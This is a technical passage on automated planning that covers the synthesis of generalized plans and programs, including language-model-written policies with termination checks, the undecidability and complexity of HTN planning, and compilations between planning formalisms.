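Another way to avoid induction is to limit the size of the plan and search among everything that fits, but even a small limit can leave many plans to search. A finite-state controller specifies an action and a next internal state for each combination of internal state and observation. With *a* actions, *o* observations and *q* internal states, there are (aq)^(qo) possible controllers. For three actions and four observations, that is about 1.7 million controllers with two internal states and more than 10¹⁷ with four.

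In 2010, Blai Bonet, Héctor Palacios and Hector Geffner used existing planners for this search. Their method translates the problem so that a planner fills in the controller while running it on a set of example problems (Segovia, Jiménez and Jonsson, 2016, *Generalized Planning With Procedural Domain Control Knowledge*). In one task, the controller has to unstack a tower until it finds a green block.

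Jiménez and Jonsson used a similar translation in 2015 for short programs with numbered lines. Each line contains an action, a conditional jump or the end marker. This program takes an agent from any cell of a grid to the corner where x and y are both 0:

```
0. decrease x
1. if x is not 0, go to line 0
2. decrease y
3. if y is not 0, go to line 2
4. end
```

The planner has two versions of every instruction, one that only writes it on an empty program line and one that carries it out once it is there. When the program reaches its end on the first example, the world resets to the start of the second, but the lines keep their contents. The planner can therefore treat all the examples as one long classical problem, and the lines it has filled in by the end form a program that solves every example. A run that returns to the same line in the same state would repeat forever, so it counts as a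 failure.

The number of possible programs grows exponentially with the number of lines, and Jiménez and Jonsson reported no program longer than six lines. Segovia and colleagues extended the method with procedures that can call one another or themselves. A stack of limited height keeps track of unfinished calls during the search. For the harder tasks, a person first divides the problem into subtasks. The planner then writes a procedure for each subtask, followed by a main program that can call them. The table shows the results with limits of one hour and 4 GB of memory. Where there are several procedures, the main program's lines come first.

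| Task | One procedure | Separate procedures for subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Carry balls to the next room | 4 lines, 1 second | 3 + 3 + 3 lines, 4 seconds |
| Find the green block in a tower | 6 lines, 85 seconds | 4 + 3 lines, 4 seconds |
| Compute a Fibonacci number | 5 lines, 3,570 seconds | 3 + 3 lines, 179 seconds |
| Sort a list | Out of memory (7 lines) | 4 + 4 lines, 30 seconds |
| Visit every cell of a grid | Out of memory (7 lines) | 4 + 2 + 4 lines, 7 seconds |
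| Move a marker to a green block | Out of memory (8 lines) | 4 + 2 + 4 lines, 13 seconds |
| Go from any cell to any other | Out of memory (10 lines) | 5 + 5 + 2 lines, 1,244 seconds |
| Visit the four corners of a grid | Out of memory (14 lines) | 5 + 5 + 5 + 3 + 5 lines, 18 seconds |
| Visit every node of a linked list | 5 lines with recursion, 5 seconds | – |
| Visit every node of a binary tree | 6 lines with recursion, 165 seconds | – |

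The planner ran out of memory searching for a single procedure of 14 lines, but it found the four-corners program, which has 23 lines in total, in 18 seconds by searching for five pieces separately. Five short searches take much less computation than one long one because the work of separate searches only adds up, while each line added to a single program multiplies the number of possible programs. However, somebody had to know what the five pieces were, which Segovia and colleagues called their strongest assumption.

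In the tree task, the agent has to remember at each branching node to come back for the other side. A deep enough tree has more branches to remember than any fixed number of internal states can record, so finite-state controllers without procedure calls can't express the solution. The recursive program can express it, and the planner derived that program from a single example tree.

All the programs found in these experiments solved every problem of their kind, but the method guarantees success only on the examples. A person or another program still has to show that each program found also solves the other problems.

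### Loops that cannot run forever

Checking each candidate program for endless loops takes time, and passing the check on ten examples does not prove that the program will stop on an eleventh. *Representation and Synthesis of C++ Programs for Generalized Planning* (Segovia-Aguas, E-Martín and Jiménez, 2022) removes the need for the check by restricting the language. The language only allows loops that move an index once through the list of objects, forward or backward, and nothing inside the loop may change that index.

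With N objects, such a loop makes exactly N passes. If loops are nested at most d deep, the resulting plan's length is at most a constant times Nᵈ, so every program in the language terminates on every problem.

Their planner, BFGP++, found this program for putting all blocks on the table, however many towers there are:

```
for every block z1:
    for every block z2:
        for every block z3:
            put down z2
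            unstack z2 from z3
```

An action whose preconditions do not hold has no effect, so the program can try every pair of blocks. This crude method works on any tower because the outermost loop repeats the sweep often enough that the order of the blocks does not matter. On a tower of three blocks, the program attempts 54 actions, of which four have an effect.

BFGP++ solved all 13 tasks in the experiments, whereas the previous method hit the one-hour time limit on seven. It found a sorting program in 0.02 seconds, compared with 130 seconds for the previous method. The improvement came from both the restriction on loops and a new tie-breaking rule that favored programs with more loops. This rule helped least when the solution needed two loops in a row instead of nested loops. One such task, moving along a corridor, took almost 12 minutes. Segovia-Aguas and colleagues then tested each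 program on twenty larger problems, with up to 1,000 blocks or lists of 5,001 elements, and all the programs passed.

The restriction excludes some useful plans. A solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n, so no program in this language solves the puzzle for every n. The language also can't express "throw the die until it shows six", because the number of throws has no upper limit. Even a program that always stops may do so without reaching the goal.

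### Generalized plans written by language models

A language model can propose a program without searching through all the shorter ones. In work published in 2024, Tom Silver and colleagues gave GPT-4 a PDDL description of a planning domain and asked it for a strategy in ordinary English. GPT-4 then turned the strategy into a Python program and debugged it with help from an automatic procedure. Stein, Hodel and colleagues report in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025) that the method performed well in five of seven domains but struggled on a larger set. Debugging the code helps little when the strategy is wrong, so they added a stage that refines the strategy itself.

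They also pointed out that asking a model to solve each problem separately costs money every time, while a generalized plan, a correct program for the whole domain, costs the same however many problems it later solves. This advantage remains even though, by late 2025, the best language models could rival leading planners on individual problems.

Python allows every kind of loop and recursion, so nothing in the language guarantees that a generated program will stop. Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, had a language model write policies in a much narrower language. Each rule in a policy has a condition and describes how certain features of the state must change. A policy can also store objects in registers and switch between modes, which are like the internal states of a controller. For clearing block A, two rules are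 enough. Let n be the number of blocks above A:

- If the hand is empty and n > 0, pick up a block so that n decreases.
- If the hand is holding a block, put it down without changing n.

A test called Sieve can prove that these rules never run forever by looking only at which features each rule raises or lowers. It goes back to earlier work by Srivastava, Immerman, Zilberstein and Geffner. Sieve looks for a step in a loop that lowers a number no other step in that loop can raise. The agent can't take such a step forever, so Sieve removes it and examines what is left. Here, picking up a block lowers n, and putting the block down doesn't raise n. Once Sieve removes the first rule, the second can't repeat on its own, so the policy terminates for every tower.

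Drexler and colleagues proved that passing this test also limits how many steps a policy can take. The same combination of mode and feature values can't occur twice, because the steps in between would form a loop, and during any loop some number or yes-or-no feature changes in one direction and never back. The policy therefore takes fewer steps than there are combinations. With k blocks above A, the hand is full or empty and n is between 0 and k, which makes 2(k + 1) combinations and at most 2k + 1 steps. The policy actually takes 2k. In general, the limit is a polynomial in the number of objects.

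The main addition to the language is the choose rule. Ordinary rules must work for every object they might select. This requirement is too strict for a puzzle such as peg solitaire, where a legal jump can make the rest of the puzzle unsolvable and there may be no easy way to tell. A choose rule marks a decision for which only one candidate has to work. The program that executes the policy tries the candidates in turn, backtracks when one fails, and follows the other rules without search. Since each path is short and never repeats itself, the program has to store only the current path, while an ordinary planner may store exponentially many states. The running time can still grow exponentially with the number of real choices.

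GPT-6 Astra wrote the policies. A checker tested whether each one terminated, then tried it on training problems, and sent any failure back to the model to correct. A second copy of the model looked for new problems on which the policy would fail. An earlier version of this method, without choose rules, had found policies that solved all test problems in 14 of 15 domains. The new experiments compared the learned policies with three general-purpose planners on 1,890 test problems, with thirty minutes and 8 GB of memory for each.

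| Domains | Problems | LAMA | BFWS | Levitron | Learned policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy uses no choose rules | 1,500 | 1,034 | 867 | 1,117 | 1,486 |
| Policy uses choose rules | 390 | 234 | 247 | 281 | 223 |
| All | 1,890 | 1,268 | 1,114 | 1,398 | 1,709 |

The policies won because of the domains where they didn't need to search. Across the other domains combined, they solved fewer problems than any of the three planners, although they beat all three in a few, such as a woodworking task. The policies also had an advantage, since they came from hours of preparation on each domain and the planners had none. Still, most policies without choose rules cost only one to three dollars in model use, and the most expensive, for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, cost about $73. The results also carried over to much larger problems. Most training problems had at most 65 objects, while the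 largest test problem had 19,615.

The checker proves termination for every problem in a domain but success only for the training problems. In the Grid domain, the policy passed all its training checks but then solved 16 of 30 test problems. The limit on running time also prevents the policies from solving the Tower of Hanoi, as it does for programs with bounded loops. The policies also cannot call one another or themselves. Drexler and colleagues left it to future work to add such calls and extend the limit on running time to cover them.

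## Why can breaking tasks into subtasks make planning undecidable?

A planner that looks for a recursive program has to find the recursion itself. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, a person writes the recursion beforehand, as methods for breaking large tasks into smaller ones, and the planner only chooses which methods to use. This is often easier than classical planning in practice, but Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, proved that no algorithm can determine for every HTN problem whether a plan exists.

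### Tasks, methods and solutions

An HTN problem has facts, states and actions, as in STRIPS, and also compound tasks, which the agent cannot carry out directly. The tasks still to be done form a task network. Tang and Bercher (2026), in *Symmetries and Other Variations of “End-Recursive” HTN Problems*, define it as a triple (T, ≺, α):

- T is a finite set of task occurrences, so the same task can appear more than once.
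- ≺ is a partial order, where t ≺ u means that t must come before u.
- α gives each occurrence the name of its task.

A method is a pair (c, tn), where doing everything in the task network tn is one permitted way to do the compound task c. To decompose an occurrence t of c, the planner replaces t with the tasks of tn. Any task that had to come before t must now come before all the new tasks, and any task that had to come after t must come after all of them. A task with no fixed order relative to t has none relative to the new tasks either, so the planner can place it between them.

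The planner begins with an initial task network, a start state and sometimes a goal. It has a solution when it has decomposed every compound task and can order the remaining actions so that they respect ≺, can be executed from the start state and end in a state that satisfies any goal given.

Suppose a van that holds one parcel has to take two parcels, p and q, from a depot to a customer. The compound task deliver-all has two methods:

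```
method 1: load a parcel x, drive to the customer, unload x,
          drive back, deliver-all
method 2: nothing
```

Using method 1 with p produces four actions followed by deliver-all. Using it again with q adds four more, and method 2 then removes the last deliver-all, leaving a plan of eight actions.

A classical planner with the goal "p and q are delivered" would also accept the first seven actions, which leave the van at the customer's. In the HTN problem they are not a solution, because no choice of methods produces them. Methods can therefore specify how the agent should do something as well as what it should achieve. Erol and colleagues give the example of a round trip to New York, which is hard to express as a goal because the traveler ends up where the trip began. In another of their examples, an agent without a driver's license has to get to New York. A classical planner might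 have the agent learn to drive, but whoever writes the methods can rule this out by allowing the driving method only if the agent already has a license.

### Two hierarchies and one loading dock

The proof of undecidability uses context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for replacing a symbol with a string of symbols, regardless of the symbols around it. For example, the rules S → aSb and S → ab produce ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Methods can encode these rules directly, with compound tasks representing the symbols still to be replaced and actions representing the final letters.

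Imagine a packer who puts red and blue parcels on a loading dock and a driver who takes them off. Each has a compound task with two methods:

| Task | Method 1 | Method 2 | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| pack | put red, pack, put blue | put red, put blue | Some reds, then equally many blues |
| collect | collect, take blue | take red, take red | Two reds, then any number of blues |

The dock has room for one parcel. "Put red" requires a free dock and leaves a red parcel on it. "Take red" requires a red parcel on the dock and frees the dock. The actions for blue parcels work the same way. The dock must be free at the start and at the end.

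The initial network contains pack and collect in no fixed order, so the planner can interleave their actions. But the dock requires a "take" of the same color immediately after every "put". A plan therefore exists only if the packer and the driver can handle the same sequence of colors. In this example, both can handle red, red, blue, blue.

The same construction works for any two context-free grammars. One becomes a hierarchy of "put" actions and the other a hierarchy of "take" actions, and a plan exists exactly when both grammars generate a common string. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of grammars, so none can decide for every HTN problem whether a plan exists.

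The result about grammars rests on a puzzle called Post's correspondence problem. Each type of domino has one word on its top half and another on its bottom half, and there are unlimited copies of each type. The puzzle asks whether some row of dominoes spells the same text along the top and the bottom. If domino 1 has "a" over "ab" and domino 2 has "bb" over "b", the row 1, 2 spells "abb" both times. One grammar can produce the top text of every possible row, followed by the numbers of the dominoes in reverse order, and another can do the same for the bottom text. In the example, both produce "abb21". The two grammars share a string exactly when the puzzle has a solution. No algorithm can always tell whether it has one, because dominoes can simulate the steps of any computer program.

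Breaking tasks into subtasks can make planning undecidable even when the world has only finitely many states. The dock has just three: free, red parcel and blue parcel. In STRIPS, a planner can cut out any part of a plan that returns to an earlier state, so with n facts it never needs more than 2ⁿ − 1 actions. In an HTN problem, the shortened sequence may no longer follow from the methods. The dock is free after every "take", but cutting out the first red parcel leaves red, blue, blue, which neither the packer nor the driver can produce.

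Unfinished tasks can pile up in the task network, which gives the planner unlimited memory. A single hierarchy whose tasks all have a fixed order works like a stack, with the next task on top. Two hierarchies whose actions can be interleaved provide two stacks, and a machine with two stacks can carry out any computation.

A planner can still find a plan whenever there is one, by trying all decompositions in order of size. If there is none, it may search forever.

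### Which ingredients the proof needs

Erol and colleagues' proof works even if every method has at most two subtasks in a fixed order. But it needs recursion, a ban on actions that come from no method, two hierarchies whose actions can be interleaved, and preconditions and effects that connect those actions. Removing one of these can make the problem decidable.

Most of the exact results come from *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning* (Alford, Bercher and Aha, 2015). The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a plan exists when actions and methods contain no variables. NEXPTIME is the exponential counterpart of NP, so every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time.

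| Restriction | All tasks in a fixed order | Order may be partly open |
|---|---|---|
| None | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |
| Recursion only in the last subtask | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| No recursion | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Planner may insert extra actions | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |

**Fixed order.** If the initial network also has a fixed order, the driver can't start until the packer has finished. Each compound task then runs without interruption, so the planner only needs to know which end states each task can reach from each starting state. It can record this in a table with one possible entry for each compound task and pair of states. If a method consists of t₁ followed by t₂, and t₁ can lead from s to s′ and t₂ from s′ to s″, then the compound task can lead from s to s″. The planner adds such entries until it finds no more. This process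 ends even when tasks are recursive because the table is finite, although ten facts and twenty compound tasks already allow about 21 million entries.

Without recursion, no task can lead back to itself, so every decomposition ends. It can still be very long. If each task consists of two copies of a smaller one, twenty levels produce more than a million actions. When their order is only partly fixed, the planner may have to write out the whole network before it can arrange the actions.

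**Recursion only at the end.** Many HTN planners use progression, which means they work through tasks in execution order. They pick a task that no other task has to precede. If it is an action, they apply it to the current state and remove it from the network. If it is a compound task, they replace it using a method. In the delivery example, the planner has removed the four actions by the time it reaches the next deliver-all, so the network never contains more than five tasks. But the packer's first method leaves another "put blue" waiting each time, so the network can grow without limit.

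Even this restricted form is as hard as classical planning. A single compound task with the methods "take any action, then do this task again" and "stop" allows every sequence of actions, so it can encode any STRIPS problem.

In some versions of HTN planning, the planner may insert actions that come from no method. According to *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning with Task Insertion (Extended Abstract)* (Alford, Bercher and Aha, 2015), the planner then no longer needs recursion. Whenever a task would lead back to itself, the planner can skip the repetition and insert the missing actions directly. At the loading dock, it could use the second method for both tasks, which gives "put red, put blue" and "take red, take red". It could then fix the mismatch by inserting another "put red" and a "take blue". The hierarchies can no longer force an exact comparison or rule out unwanted steps, so a planner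 might insert the driving lessons that the New York methods were written to exclude.

Removing all ordering constraints also makes the problem easier. Lauer, Zhang and colleagues, in *I Always Told My Mom That Order Is Overrated* (2026), proved that HTN planning is PSPACE-complete if neither the methods nor the initial network may specify any order. The hierarchy then constrains only how many times each action occurs. The packer's task would require equal numbers of red and blue parcels but would not distinguish "red, blue" from "blue, red", so the planner could not use it to compare strings.

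A small change in the form of the methods can make planning undecidable. Tang and Bercher considered methods that contain at most one compound task each. If that task always comes after the method's actions, or always before them, the problem is PSPACE-complete, however many compound tasks the initial network contains. But if the task comes first in some methods and last in others, the problem is undecidable even with only two unordered compound tasks in the initial network. The packer's methods can be rewritten in this form by replacing "put red, pack, put blue" with "put red, pack-2", where pack-2 stands for "pack, put blue".

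Tang and Bercher also noticed that later researchers had credited Erol and colleagues with a result about methods whose compound task comes last. Their 1994 definition, by Erol and colleagues, also allows actions after the compound task. The confusion may have come from a note in that paper's table, which describes the narrower class. The complexity is the same for both classes.

A decidable planning problem can still be impractical to solve. Suppose every network, including the initial one, contains at most one compound task, but other actions may run alongside it. *Computational Complexity of Planning for Recursive Primitive Task Networks* (Zhang and Bercher, 2025) reports that other researchers had recently proved this case Ackermann-complete. An algorithm exists, but its worst-case running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

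### Comparing planning languages by their sets of plans

Complexity measures how hard it is to find out whether a plan exists. Höller, Behnke and colleagues, in *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems* (2014), proposed a different comparison, which asks what sets of plans each planning language can define. They treated every action as a letter and every plan as a string, so that the set of all plans for a problem is a formal language. They could then use standard classes of formal languages:

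- A set is regular if a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize its strings.
- It is context-free if such a machine can do so with the help of one stack.
- It is context-sensitive if a machine can do so with memory proportional to the length of the string.

Each class contains the ones before it. The table also includes results on STRIPS from a second paper by the same group, *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages* (2016).

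| Planning language | Sets of plans it can define | Example |
|---|---|---|
| STRIPS | Some regular sets | Knock any number of times |
| HTN with inserted actions | More regular sets, but not all | Knock at least twice |
| STRIPS with conditional effects | Exactly the regular sets | Knock 3, 6, 9, ... times |
| HTN without recursion | Exactly the finite sets | Knock three times |
| HTN with a fixed order | Exactly the context-free sets | Load any number of identical parcels, then unload equally many |
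| HTN with a partly open order | All context-free and some other context-sensitive sets | Do this with two vans, mixing their actions freely |

Plain STRIPS can't require three knocks in a row. An action without conditional effects always adds and deletes the same facts, so repeating it immediately changes nothing, and if three knocks reach the goal, one does too. With conditional effects, the first knock can add a fact that makes the next knock have a different effect.

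A person could get around this limit by defining three actions, knock-1, knock-2 and knock-3. Such renaming would make several of the classes identical, and the comparison does not allow it. The comparison also doesn't account for the size of the problem description, so it can't show how long a description a language needs for a given set of plans, which may matter more to someone choosing a planning language.

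Comparing the sets of plans that formalisms can define reveals differences that comparing their complexity does not. Unordered HTN planning is exactly as hard as STRIPS planning, but Lauer and colleagues showed that it can define sets of plans that STRIPS cannot. A partially ordered HTN can define sets of plans that are not context-free even when its actions have no preconditions or effects, although deciding whether a plan exists is then only in NP.

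These results also show that task hierarchies do more than give an ordinary planner hints, which settles an older disagreement with researchers who had dismissed them as an "efficiency hack". Erol and colleagues had already shown in 1994 that HTNs can define sets of plans that no STRIPS problem can.

### Why HTN planners are useful anyway

The undecidability result applies to algorithms that must handle every possible hierarchy. People who write methods for a real job rarely need two recursive tasks whose outputs must be compared action by action. They can usually fix the order of most subtasks or put the recursion last, which guarantees that the planner can finish.

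Good methods also remove most of the search. With ten parcels at the depot, the delivery plan has forty actions, but the planner's only real choice is which parcel to take next, and every choice works. A planner that tries method 1 before method 2 never has to undo a delivery. This guidance comes entirely from whoever writes the methods. The hierarchy "take any action, then continue" leaves all the search to the planner.

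SHOP2, from the University of Maryland, plans tasks in the order they will be executed, so it can always use the current state to choose a method. PANDA, from Ulm University, can also use heuristics, which estimate how much work remains. The theory has helped in designing such heuristics. Zhang and Bercher note that heuristics for HTN planning build on simplified problems in which either the planner may insert actions or the actions delete no facts.

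The 2023 International Planning Competition had six HTN tracks, and planners based on PANDA won all of them. The results also fit the theory, since Lauer and colleagues report a clear gap between how well planners solved problems with a fixed order and problems with a partly open one. The system that won two of the three tracks for partly open order avoided the harder problem by first converting each problem into one with a fixed order, as Wu, Olz and colleagues explain in *Grounded (Lifted) Linearizer at the IPC 2023*. Such a conversion can remove every solution, as it would at the loading dock, where neither person can finish before the other starts. The system's wins suggest that few of the competition's problems required mixing the steps of different tasks in this way.

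Mistakes in hand-written methods become the planner's mistakes. If the van in the delivery example starts at the customer's, the planner reports that no plan exists, because method 1 begins with loading a parcel at the depot. Driving back to the depot first would solve the problem, but no method allows this. A report of "no plan" therefore means only that the methods provide none. Alford and colleagues observe that complete and effective sets of methods can be difficult to write.

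Letting the planner insert actions would fix this omission. Alford, Bercher and Aha point out in *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning with Task Insertion* that the person writing the hierarchy can then specify only part of it and leave the planner to add what is missing. Insertion works better when methods serve as advice than when they are meant to exclude dangerous or forbidden steps.

Some mistakes affect only the search. If deliver-all comes first instead of last in method 1, the methods still allow the same deliveries, but a planner that works in the order of execution may keep expanding deliver-all and never reach an action. Tang and Bercher gave an efficient procedure for rewriting such methods so that the recursion comes last. When a step is missing, like the drive to the depot, no such procedure can determine what the writer intended.

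## Can a richer plan language be translated into a simple one?

Tang and Bercher's procedure rewrites an HTN problem as an easier HTN problem, whereas a compilation systematically translates problems from one planning language into another. If a program can translate a rich language into STRIPS, people can write problems in the rich language and still use the fastest STRIPS planners, so the extra features add very little work for the planner.

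Negative preconditions can be translated into positive ones. Suppose a robot may enter a room only if the door is not locked, but the planner accepts only positive preconditions. The translation adds a second fact, "the door is unlocked", and changes every action that affects the lock so that it adds one of the two facts and deletes the other. The number of actions and the length of the plans stay the same. Preconditions with alternatives can be just as easy to translate. If the robot needs a key or an open door, the translation replaces the action with two actions, one for each alternative.

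In their lecture slides *Principles of AI Planning*, Nebel and Mattmüller (2013) call a feature "syntactic sugar" if a translation can remove it in this way. But some translations produce far more actions or much longer plans, and then the planner "will probably choke".

### Equal difficulty, unequal brevity

Nebel (2000), in *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms*, studied a family of languages that ranges from plain STRIPS to one with conditional effects, arbitrary logical formulas as conditions, and incomplete state descriptions. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for all of them, so complexity classes don't show which features are easy to translate.

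Bäckström and Jonsson (2011) showed in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal* that planning remains PSPACE-complete even if working out the result of a single action means solving another PSPACE-complete problem. Plain STRIPS planning is already PSPACE-complete because its plans can be very long, so the more powerful actions don't move planning into a higher complexity class.

Bäckström and Jonsson therefore distinguish a language's computational power, which is the range of problems it can encode, from its expressive power, which is how naturally and briefly it can state them. STRIPS can encode every problem in PSPACE. They compare it to a Turing machine, the simple model computer of complexity theory, which can run any program but is awkward to program.

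Changing how the input is measured reveals some of the hidden differences between the languages. A limit of one million steps normally takes seven digits to write. If it is written as a million ones instead, the input is at least as long as any plan within the limit, so a long plan no longer makes the problem look hard. By this measure, STRIPS planning is only NP-complete, while planning with actions that each require solving an NP-complete scheduling problem is probably harder. The method still can't separate plain STRIPS from STRIPS with conditional effects, because a computer can apply either kind of action quickly. Separating those two requires comparing the sizes of the descriptions and the plans.

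### What a translation must preserve

Nebel's tool for this comparison is the compilation scheme. It translates a planning domain, meaning the facts and actions, into a domain in another language. It must meet three conditions:

- The translated problem has a plan exactly when the original has one.
- The scheme translates the domain without looking at the start state or the goal. It may convert these separately, but only fact by fact and in polynomial time.
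- The translated domain is at most polynomially larger than the original.

If a translation scheme could look at the whole problem, it could solve that problem first and then output a tiny one with the same answer, and all these languages would count as equally expressive. Nebel sets no limit on how long it takes to translate the domain, so a proof that no scheme exists holds however much computing power is available.

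Schemes also differ in how much longer they make the plans. Let ℓ be the length of the original plan and ℓ′ the length of the translated one, with constants c and k and a polynomial p:

| Plan size preserved | Limit on the new length |
|---|---|
| Exactly | ℓ′ ≤ ℓ + k |
| Linearly | ℓ′ ≤ cℓ + k |
| Polynomially | ℓ′ ≤ p(ℓ, size of the original problem) |

With linear growth, a one-step plan may become a ten-step plan, but ten steps must then be enough however many facts the domain contains.

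### Removing conditional effects

In the earlier truck example, driving to the depot also moves any parcels aboard. With k parcels, the driving action has k conditional effects, one for each parcel.

One way to remove conditional effects is to write a separate driving action for each possible load. With two parcels, the four actions are driving with both, with only the first, with only the second, or with neither. Each action has its load as a precondition and has no conditional effects. Plans stay the same length, but k parcels require 2ᵏ driving actions. Gazen and Knoblock proposed this method in 1997, and most researchers thought it could not be improved.

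Nebel proved that conditional effects cannot be translated into simple actions if plans may grow only linearly. The proof uses an action that copies many facts at once, but the argument also works for a truck that takes whichever parcels are aboard to a depot. Suppose a translation for 30 parcels has 900 simple actions and needs at most three of them per drive. There are about 730 million sequences of up to three actions but more than a billion possible loads, so two different loads must share a sequence. Some parcel is in only one of these loads. Simple actions make the same changes whatever the truck is carrying, so the sequence puts this parcel at the depot even when it was never aboard. The translated problem then has a plan for something impossible in the original.

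More actions or steps only mean that the failure occurs at a larger k. If the number of steps is fixed and the number of actions is polynomial in k, the number of sequences is also polynomial, but the number of loads doubles with each added parcel.

If plans may grow polynomially, Nebel's second method avoids the explosion by splitting the drive into small bookkeeping steps:

| Step | Precondition | Effect |
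|---|---|---|
| Start | No other action in progress | Testing begins; other actions must wait |
| Test parcel i: aboard | Testing; i in the truck | i tested; note "deliver i" |
| Test parcel i: not aboard | Testing; i not in the truck | i tested |
| End testing | All k parcels tested | Delivery begins |
| Deliver parcel i | Delivery in progress; note "deliver i" | i at the depot; note erased |
| Finish | Delivery in progress; no notes left | Truck at the depot; other actions may resume |

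The notes are necessary because conditional effects happen simultaneously. If everyone at a table passes a card to the left at the same moment, each person passes the card they already held. A planner that carried out the passes one at a time could send the first card all the way around. With notes, the planner completes every test before it changes anything.

For the truck, this method needs 3k + 3 actions and at most 2k + 3 steps:

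| Parcels | Driving actions, one per load | Steps per drive | Actions with bookkeeping | Steps per drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 12 | up to 9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 33 | up to 23 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 63 | up to 43 |

Nebel classified the other features in the same way. A translation can remove negative preconditions without lengthening plans. Removing arbitrary logical formulas from preconditions, like removing conditional effects, takes more than linear growth in plan length, but polynomial growth is enough. If the descriptions of the state are also incomplete, even polynomial growth is not enough, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Nebel suggests that a feature is easy to add to a planner if it needs at most linear growth, probably requires major changes if it needs polynomial growth, and is a serious problem if it needs more.

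### Turning missing knowledge into facts

Conformant planning is the search for one sequence of actions that works from every possible start state. Palacios and Geffner, in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*, translate even these problems into classical ones by adding facts about what the agent knows.

Their simplest version replaces each fact L with two new facts, "the agent knows that L is true" and "the agent knows that L is false". If neither holds, the agent doesn't know. The translated problem has no uncertainty, because each of the new facts is definitely true or false at the start. An effect "if C, then L" becomes two rules:

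- If the agent knows that C is true, it now knows that L is true.
- Unless the agent knows that C is false, it no longer knows that L is false.

Every plan found this way also works in the original problem, but the method misses plans that depend on reasoning by cases. For example, the agent can disarm the bomb by dunking both packages. But it never knows which package holds the bomb, so under these rules it never learns that the bomb is disarmed.

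The full translation adds facts of the form KL/t, which mean "if t was true at the start, L is true now". It also adds merge actions, which combine the cases:

| Fact | At the start | After dunking package 1 | After dunking package 2 | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmed, if the bomb was in package 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disarmed, if the bomb was in package 2 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
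| Known to be disarmed | No | No | No | Yes |

Deleting the merge step from the finished plan leaves the sequence that the agent should carry out.

One assumption t for each possible start state is always enough, but there may be exponentially many start states, and often far fewer assumptions are needed. With ten pairs of packages and one bomb in each pair, there are 1,024 possible start states, but the planner can treat each pair separately, so two assumptions per pair, or 20 in total, are enough. Palacios and Geffner define conformant width as, roughly, the number of separate uncertainties that the planner has to consider together to establish a single goal or precondition. The complete translation grows exponentially only with this width, which is small in most benchmark domains. T0, the best planner in the conformant track of the 2006 International Planning Competition, was based on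 this method.

No polynomial-time translation can turn every conformant problem into a classical one. With conditional effects, conformant planning is EXPSPACE-complete while classical planning is PSPACE-complete, and EXPSPACE provably contains problems that PSPACE does not. The translated problems still contain conditional effects, so the classical planner must either handle them or remove them, with the drawbacks Nebel described.

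### Turning a program into extra preconditions

Baier, Fritz and McIlraith, in *Exploiting Procedural Domain Control Knowledge in State-of-the-Art Planners*, translate programs that guide a planner. A person who knows the domain writes a program with tests, loops and open choices, and the planner may return only plans that follow it. For example, this program clears block A:

```
while A is not clear:
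    choose a block and put it on the table
```

The translation numbers the positions in the program and adds a fact for the current one. (The searches for controllers and short programs described earlier use a similar device.) Each action is possible only at the right position, and extra actions carry out the tests and jumps:

| Position | Possible step | Next position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test that A is not clear | 2 |
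| 1 | Test that A is clear | 5 (end) |
| 2 | Put a block on the table and remember which one | 3 |
| 3 | Forget the block | 4 |
| 4 | Do nothing | 1 |

The translation takes polynomial time, and any planner that accepts the relevant version of PDDL can solve the translated problem. The planner still produces a sequence of actions for one particular tower, and the loop only limits which sequences it may consider. The programs cannot contain procedures, so they cannot be recursive.

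This guidance could make a planner significantly faster on three domains from the fifth International Planning Competition, but good performance sometimes depended on search heuristics that Baier and colleagues designed for the translated problems.

### What a translation can lose

Special heuristics can be necessary because many fast planners estimate the distance to the goal as if actions never deleted facts. In a translated program, the agent then never leaves a position in the program once it has reached it. Soon the estimate has the agent at several positions at once, so the order the program was meant to enforce has little effect on it. For conformant planning, however, translation improved the guidance because Palacios and Geffner could use classical planning heuristics unchanged, and these had been more successful than heuristics for searching belief states.

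Translation also makes plans longer. For a tower with seven blocks above A, the translated program takes 29 steps to make seven moves, and three drives with 20 parcels could take 129 steps. Nebel observed that planners at the time could handle significantly fewer than 100 steps, so a translation that lengthens plans polynomially seemed to be of little practical use. Some planners can carry out independent actions in the same time step, which would reduce the problem, since many of the bookkeeping steps don't depend on one another.

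Bookkeeping also creates many versions of the same plan. The planner can test ten parcels in more than 3.6 million different orders, and may waste time exploring them unless the translation fixes the order. A program can delete the extra steps from a finished plan, but anyone trying to find out why the planner failed has to work through intermediate states containing position numbers and notes that were not in the original problem.

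### Shorter descriptions can be harder to use

A planner repeatedly consults its action descriptions during the search, and a short description can make this slow. Scheck, Niveau and Zanuttini (2021), in *Knowledge Compilation for Nondeterministic Action Languages*, compared several languages for actions with uncertain outcomes. Unlike Nebel, they required a translation to keep the same facts and give each action exactly the same possible results. Such strict translations can also be used to count or list plans.

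One language describes an action with a logical formula about the facts before and after it. A computer can check in linear time whether a given state is a possible result by filling in the values and evaluating the formula. But the formula, like Green's logic, has to specify everything that stays the same. PDDL descriptions leave this out, so they can be much shorter.

The same check is NP-complete for a version of PDDL with uncertain outcomes. For example, a button might set n hidden switches at random, with each position of each switch lighting certain lamps. Describing the button takes only two lists of lamps per switch. But checking whether one press could light every lamp amounts to solving the satisfiability problem, a standard NP-complete problem, with the switches as variables and the lamps as conditions to satisfy.

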